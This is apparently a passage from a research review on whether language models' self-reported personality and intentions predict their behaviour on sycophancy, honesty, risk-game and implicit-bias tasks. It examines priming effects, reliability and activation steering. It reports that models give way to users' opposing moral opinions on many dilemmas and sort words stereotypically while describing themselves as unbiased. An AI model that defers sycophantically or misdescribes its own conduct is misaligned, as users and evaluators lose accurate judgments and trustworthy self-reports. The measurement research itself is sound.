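Han and colleagues tested whether a model's behavior varies with its self-description. They gave 12 trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the BFI and a questionnaire about self-regulation. The behavioral tasks were the card game and the tests of bias, honesty and sycophancy that Kocielnik and colleagues also used. Each model completed every questionnaire and task 27 times, under different prompts, temperatures and random seeds. The researchers then used regressions to predict the task scores from the trait scores, and compared the direction of each association with the direction found in people. They analyzed each model separately and also pooled models by size and family.

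About 24 percent of the associations were significant, and 52 percent of those had the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Across all associations, agreement with human patterns was 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen 3 235B. Only Qwen's agreement was clearly better than chance.

The nearly even split between expected and opposite directions suggests that either traits relate to behavior differently in models than in humans, or many of the significant results come from chance and from including six related traits in one regression. If models followed human patterns and random error had only weakened them, few associations would be significant, and most of those would have the direction seen in humans.

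The single-model results are hard to interpret, though, because a trait score can predict behavior within one model only if it varies between conditions. Han and colleagues showed that training makes self-descriptions more stable, which leaves less variation, and their regressions also allow for a separate baseline under each prompt and temperature. Much of the remaining variation is chance differences between reruns, and there is no reason to expect that to predict behavior. A questionnaire that distinguishes between models very well could fail this test because each model answers it so consistently. The paper's main results include stability tests for the questionnaires but no reliability figures for the tasks, so readers can't calculate how strong a correlation was possible.

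Personas avoid part of this problem because they change models' self-descriptions a great deal. When the researchers told models to be agreeable, self-rated agreeableness predicted whether the instruction was present (standardized coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4), while sycophancy barely did (−.05 to .32). Telling models to show self-control raised their self-rated self-control but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in the card game. Lack of variation in the trait scores can't explain these results, though a noisy sycophancy task could explain them in part. Agreeableness is also much broader than giving way to a user on a moral dilemma, so the link would be modest even in people.

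Song and colleagues found a similar contrast with demographic personas, such as a woman, a person over 80 or someone on the political left. The personas changed the models' PVQ-40 profiles in ways that resembled real differences between groups in a large European survey. The average cosine similarity was .60 for the profiles and −.03 for the likely replies, where 1 means changes in exactly the same direction and 0 means unrelated changes.

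The individual similarities behind that average form a pattern that random error would not be expected to produce. For the likely replies, the similarity was .62 for the female persona and −.59 for the male one, and .65 for the left-wing persona and −.69 for the right-wing one. The human differences between such groups run in opposite directions. If every persona shifted the likely replies in much the same way, the shift would therefore resemble one group in each pair and be the reverse of the other. The likely replies may have depended more on the presence of a persona than on its content, while the questionnaire answers followed the content.

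### Where questionnaires have done better

Serapio-García and colleagues were more favorable, judging personality scores to be reliable and valid for some models under some prompts. Larger models trained to follow instructions had the best results. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* counts 8 of their 18 models as meeting the standard. The correlations compare simulated people, each based on a short biography that a model adopted, rather than different models.

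Much of the evidence for validity came from other questionnaires. For example, a simulated person with a high neuroticism score should also report more negative feelings on a separate test. This checks whether the model's scores correlate across tests as people's do, but a shared bias can contribute to those correlations. Scores will correlate if the model answers every questionnaire from one broad impression of a character, or if it presents some characters more favorably than others.

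Models also wrote social media posts under prompts that set the level of a trait, and software that estimates personality from text rated the posts. The ratings correlated well with the questionnaire scores obtained under the same prompts. This supports the questionnaire, because the posts are open-ended and their ratings don't depend on how the model uses an answer scale. But the result applies to models playing a described character. A prompt that asks for an extremely extraverted person directly affects both the questionnaire answers and the posts, so the two can agree even if the model's scores without such a prompt don't predict its behavior.

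This can be reconciled with the negative findings. Han and colleagues also found that personas reliably change self-reports, but they tested behavior with tasks such as a card game or a moral dilemma, where a described character has less obvious effects than in a post about the character's day. A company therefore has some reason to use a questionnaire to check whether a chatbot will keep up an assigned personality in its writing. There is much less evidence to support using one to predict which of several models, without an assigned character, will take more risks or write fairer reference letters.

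## When the behavior itself does not repeat

Even a perfect questionnaire can't predict a behavior score that varies randomly each time it is measured. Han and colleagues published no reliability figures for their behavioral tasks. In a later study, Kocielnik and colleagues, who included much of the same team, ran each task in two settings and reported how well the scores agreed.

### One conversation or two

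The later study compares the BFI with a questionnaire based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. In this theory from social psychology, intentions are the most direct cause of what people do. Intentions depend on people's attitude to the behavior, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have.

Each statement in the questionnaire names a task and a policy for it, as in "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently". The model rates 13 such statements from 1 to 7 for each of two policies per task:

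| Task | What the model does | The two policies |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Answers 30 knowledge questions and states its confidence twice | Calibrated confidence; stable confidence |
| Sycophancy | Judges 52 moral dilemmas, then judges them again after a user disagrees | Independent judgment; deferring when uncertain |
| Card game | Turns over up to 32 cards in each of 20 rounds, where a loss card wipes out the round's gains | Loss-averse; gain-seeking |
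| Implicit bias | Sorts words into two social groups | Unbiased; fast and intuitive |

Each of the 11 models has 54 data points per task, from two policies and 27 combinations of temperature, seed and system prompt. Each point's behavior score measures how closely the model followed the policy named in the questionnaire. The task came after the questionnaire in the same conversation in one setting, and in a new conversation with the same temperature, seed and system prompt in the other. Neither setting included an instruction to act consistently.

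The next table gives the pooled results, which use attitude ratings for honesty and intention ratings for the other tasks. Consistency is the correlation between a model's scores in the two settings. The last column gives the reliability ceiling calculated from the two consistencies.

| Task | Trait–behavior correlation, one conversation | Trait–behavior correlation, separate conversations | Self-report consistency | Behavior consistency | Rough ceiling |
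|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 | .60 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 | none |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 | .31 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 | .71 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation was .40 excluding the implicit-bias task, close to the human figure of .47 for intentions and behavior. In separate conversations, only two models kept a clearly positive correlation across all tasks, Llama 3.3 70B (.66) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (.65). Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from .72 to −.14.

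### What the rough ceilings suggest

Taken at face value, the honesty correlation of .53 is close to its ceiling of .60, so attitudes and behavior would correlate at about .88 without random error. The implicit-bias correlation is also close to its limit, but negative. For the card game, dividing the correlation of .12 by its ceiling of .31 gives .39, which would mean that the unreliability of both scores makes a moderate relation look weak. The ceiling for sycophancy is undefined because the product of its consistencies is negative.

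These calculations are only illustrative, because the two settings aren't interchangeable versions of one test. The questionnaire comes first in both, so the two self-reports are close to ordinary reruns. But the behavioral task follows a questionnaire in one setting and starts a new conversation in the other. A behavior consistency of .45 therefore reflects both random error and any effect of the questionnaire. The researchers would have to run the task in at least two new conversations per condition to measure how reliable behavior is there, and that reliability might be much higher than .45.

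Pooling also hides differences between models. In separate conversations, three models had honesty correlations of .86, .95 and .97, while seven had correlations of .15 or lower. The pooled value of .53 describes neither group, and a ceiling calculated from pooled consistencies may not apply to any single model.

### How a questionnaire can create a correlation

Self-reported sycophancy correlated at .47 with sycophantic behavior when both were measured in one conversation, even though behavior in that setting was unrelated, on average, to behavior in a new one. The correlation probably arose because the questionnaire influenced what the models did next.

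After rating statements about independent judgment, the models gave way to the user on practically none of the dilemmas. After rating statements about deferring, they gave way on 43 percent. In a new conversation with no questionnaire, they gave way on 55 percent. A behavior score that counts how often a model follows the named policy turns these averages into the following values:

| Setting | Gave way | Score for independence | Score for deferring |
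|---|---|---|---|
| After rating independence | 0% | 1.00 | |
| After rating deferring | 43% | | .43 |
| New conversation | 55% | .45 | .55 |

Suppose a model rates independence above deferring. In one conversation, its behavior score is also higher for independence (1.00) than for deferring (.43), so ratings and behavior correlate positively. In a new conversation, it scores .45 for independence and .55 for deferring, so the correlation is negative even though its ratings haven't changed.

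The new conversation mentions no policy, so the same behavior counts twice, once against each policy, and the two scores always add up to 1. Every model therefore has the same average behavior score, and the slope relating models' average ratings to their average behavior scores should be zero. The published results fit this account, with slopes of 0.00 in separate conversations for sycophancy, the card game and implicit bias.

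It would also explain some strongly negative correlations behind the pooled consistency of −.02. For Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, sycophancy in the two settings correlated at about −.9. Random error would give correlations near zero. These models instead almost never gave way when the questionnaire was in the conversation and usually did when it was absent. Their behavior may have been quite regular within each setting, even though it looks unrepeatable when the settings are compared.

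Kocielnik and colleagues call this effect priming and recommend testing self-report and behavior in separate conversations when the aim is to predict how a deployed model will act. Lin gives similar advice about repeated questionnaires, so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. An auditor who gave a model a questionnaire about its independence and then tested its behavior in the same conversation could conclude that it hardly ever gives way to users, even though it would give way on most dilemmas if it hadn't answered the questionnaire first.

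### Two clusters instead of a trend

The scoring also affects how to read the other correlations. On every task except the card game, the data points form two separate clusters, one for each policy, so the correlation depends mainly on whether the policy with the higher ratings also has the higher behavior scores. It is weak evidence of whether a model follows a policy more closely in conditions where it endorses that policy more strongly.

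For implicit bias, the models gave high intention ratings to sorting words without bias and low ratings to sorting them intuitively. Their sorting was strongly stereotyped in both settings, so behavior scores were low for the unbiased policy and high for the intuitive one. This mismatch alone can produce a correlation of about −.6. It also makes the behavior look almost perfectly consistent, at .98, because the gap between the two policies recurs in every condition.

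Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the negative correlation as compensatory effort, a pattern from studies of people, where those who try hardest to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. The clusters support the simpler conclusion that the models describe themselves as unbiased but sort words in a biased way. They don't show that a stronger intention goes with more bias. When the researchers instead compared the difference in ratings between the two policies with the difference in raw bias, the correlation was only .16.

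The same analysis gave a correlation of −.02 for sycophancy, so a model was not more independent in the conditions where it preferred independence more strongly. For the card game, the correlation was .46, twice the original. In that game, intention and behavior also rose together within each policy, which makes it the study's best evidence of a gradual relation between the two, at least within one conversation.

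Honesty needs separate caution because its two policies have different outcomes: how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and how little its confidence changes when the model is asked again. If models do better on one outcome in every condition and also prefer the corresponding policy, the correlation will be high in both settings even if changes in attitude are unrelated to changes in behavior.

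### Why the Big Five correlations are near zero

The BFI barely predicted behavior, even when its answers were in the same conversation as the task. On honesty, sycophancy and the card game, the most predictive trait correlated with behavior at only .06 to .07. The researchers tested 88 combinations of model, task and trait. Three were significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the expected direction. With the behavior-specific questionnaire, 41 of 77 combinations were significant in the expected direction.

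The contrast overstates the advantage of specific questions. The specific questionnaire covered two opposite policies in every condition, which produced large differences in both ratings and behavior. The BFI includes no policy, so its scores varied only with temperature, seed and three short system prompts. Within a model, the trait scores had SDs of only .13 to .21 points, and most of that variation was due to chance. The table compares the scores' agreement between the two settings with Cronbach's alpha. The alphas for the parameter conditions include GPT-4o Mini, whose answers barely varied.

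| Trait | Agreement, parameter conditions | Agreement, personas | Alpha, parameter conditions | Alpha, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .01 | .61 | .67 | .80 |
| Conscientiousness | .03 | .06 | .69 | .82 |
| Extraversion | .02 | .33 | .24 | .86 |
| Agreeableness | .07 | .17 | .61 | .79 |
| Neuroticism | .10 | .14 | .72 | .83 |

Alpha can be misleading here, as the conscientiousness scores under personas show. The items agreed well with each other (.82), yet a model's scores under the same persona hardly agreed from one conversation to the next (.06). The model answered all 44 items in one block, so a chance leaning in its early answers could carry over to the later ones. Such a shared leaning raises alpha, although it disappears in the next conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues rely on the alphas when they argue that measurement noise doesn't explain the failure to predict behavior.

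With reliabilities of .01 to .10, the ceiling on the observed correlation would be between .10 and .32 even if behavior were perfectly repeatable. A true correlation of .20, which is about as high as broad traits usually reach in people, would appear as .02 to .06. The pooled Big Five correlations have intervals of roughly ±.13, so the study had little chance of detecting a correlation that small. The near-zero results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether models with higher trait scores behave differently from other models.

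Within one conversation, even a chance answer stays in the prompt and could prime the behavior that follows, so the usual ceiling on the correlation doesn't strictly apply. The lack of any correlation suggests that small differences in Big Five answers had no such influence. However, having the questionnaire in the conversation did affect behavior. After the BFI, the models turned over an average of 13.2 cards, compared with 8.9 in a new conversation, and gave way on 17 percent of dilemmas instead of 55 percent. Like a change of wording that shifts all scores evenly, this can alter average behavior considerably without creating a correlation.

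Personas allow a fairer test of openness because they raised the agreement between openness scores from different conversations to .61. With personas, openness correlated .21 with the number of cards turned over when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, about the same as in humans. This may be chance, since it was the largest of eight Big Five correlations under personas, and no trait correlated above .07 with behavior when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations.

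Personas also made the specific questionnaire more repeatable, but in separate conversations the honesty correlation fell from .53 to .38 and the sycophancy correlation rose only from −.07 to .09. More reliable self-reports could not have raised the correlations much. For intention, agreement rose from .53 to .67, which raises the maximum possible correlation by only about 12 percent.

### Stable across wordings but not across answer orders

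Whether a behavior score looks reliable can also depend on which feature of the task researchers vary. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 open models through their training. Each test begins with a person's short account of a moral choice, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable". A user then states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The score is how much more often the verdict changes after the opposing opinion than after the neutral remark.

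They repeated this for 240 accounts to learn which ones make a model give way most, so the data points in their reliability estimates are accounts within a single model. For OLMo-3 7B Instruct, the estimate was .92 across two wordings of the user's opinion but −.01 across two orders of the answer options. A researcher who varied only the wording would have judged the measure highly reliable, even though how much an account seemed to make the model give way with "wrong" listed first did not predict how much it seemed to do so with "acceptable" listed first.

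Part of the problem is that the same pressure raises a probability more when it starts near .50 than when it starts near 0 or 1. Suppose an opposing opinion adds 1 to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), that a model changes its verdict on an account. If the probability of a change is .50 after a neutral remark, the opinion raises it to .73, an increase of .23. If the starting probability is .05, the opinion raises it to only about .12, an increase about a third as large. For OLMo-3 7B Instruct, the order of the options strongly changed the starting probabilities for individual accounts, so it also changed which accounts could show a large increase.

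| Model | Scale | Reliability across wordings | Reliability across answer orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | Probability | .92 | −.01 |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | Log-odds | .70 | .71 |
| Apertus v1 8B | Log-odds | .98 | .09 |
| Tülu-3 70B | Log-odds | .98 | .97 |

Measured in log-odds, the pattern for OLMo-3 7B Instruct was about equally reliable in both respects, while the pattern for Apertus v1 8B still depended heavily on answer order. For Tülu-3 70B, neither change mattered much. Huang and Cai also compared two conversation layouts, one with plain speaker names and one with each model's own chat format. The patterns for an opposing opinion correlated between .72 and .96 across the two layouts for 11 of 17 released models, but only between .18 and .54 for the other six.

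These figures can't be used as reliabilities in a study that compares models. Answer order had almost no average effect on verdicts because it raised the probability of "wrong" for some accounts and lowered it for others. A model's overall rate of giving way could therefore stay nearly the same while the accounts on which it gave way changed. Overall rates might be adequate for choosing between models, but a developer who wants to know which requests are risky also needs the model to give way on the same requests when it is tested again.

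### A noisy measure or no disposition

When a model's behavior scores don't agree, the model may have a lasting disposition that each score measures poorly, or it may have no such disposition. Averaging the scores helps only in the first case. According to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), an unstable benchmark can't predict behavior even within its own narrow test. That warning is fair for a single score, but an average of many unstable scores may still be stable.

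Suppose two single scores correlate at only .05 across 25 models. The standard error is about .20, so the correlation is indistinguishable from zero. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts that averages of 50 scores would have a reliability of .72, which is easy to detect. If the models had no lasting differences, the averages would stay uncorrelated however many scores were averaged.

Figures from Kocielnik and colleagues allow a rough version of this test for sycophancy. In separate conversations under personas, differences between models accounted for 16 percent of the variance in single observations, a reliability of .16. With about 150 observations per model, the formula predicts a reliability of .97 for the averages. The published coefficient for how consistently the observations ranked the models was .98. The two figures come from the same data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation,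 and both apply only to these dilemmas and this format. Still, they suggest that the models differ in how readily they give way, and that single observations measure this difference poorly.

This is compatible with the behavior consistency of −.02 because the units of analysis differ. The −.02 comes from comparing conditions within one model, such as two random seeds. A model that gave way on exactly 55 percent of dilemmas in every condition would have a perfectly stable disposition, but there would be no variation between conditions to correlate.

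A clearer test would give many models the task in new conversations, with no questionnaire, and vary the dilemmas, the wording and the answer order. The researcher would divide each model's scores into two sets with no dilemmas in common and check whether the correlation between the two sets' averages rises as the sets grow. If it rises as the formula predicts, single scores are noisy measures of a disposition. If it stays near zero even in large sets, the models have no lasting difference on this behavior. Running half the conversations after a questionnaire would also show whether models are consistent within each context but rank differently between the two. The reversals in Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 suggest that this happens.

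Evidence from inside models suggests that at least some dispositions are narrow. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026), Kocielnik, Song and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activations while it runs, on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They applied the same pattern during two questionnaires and two risk games, all in separate conversations. One game was the card task. In the other, each pump of a balloon increases both the reward and the chance that the balloon bursts.

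Patterns derived from descriptions of risk-taking people clearly changed self-reports in 31 of 40 tests but changed behavior in none of 40. Patterns derived from a model's own choices in a game changed behavior in all 16 tests but had only weak effects on self-reports. A noisy behavior measure is a poor explanation for why the description-based patterns did not change behavior, because the choice-based patterns affected it strongly. The researchers also calculated every outcome from answer probabilities, which removes random variation from sampling.

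The patterns based on choices kept only 7 percent of their effect when the researchers applied them to the other game. If one general disposition toward risk controlled both games, far more of the effect should have carried over. However, a pattern taken from one game may miss a broader disposition because it mostly reflects that game's cues, such as choosing a large number of cards. Steering also shows what can change a model's behavior, which may differ from what makes one model more cautious than another. Comparing many models' average scores on several risk games would directly test whether some models are generally more cautious than others.
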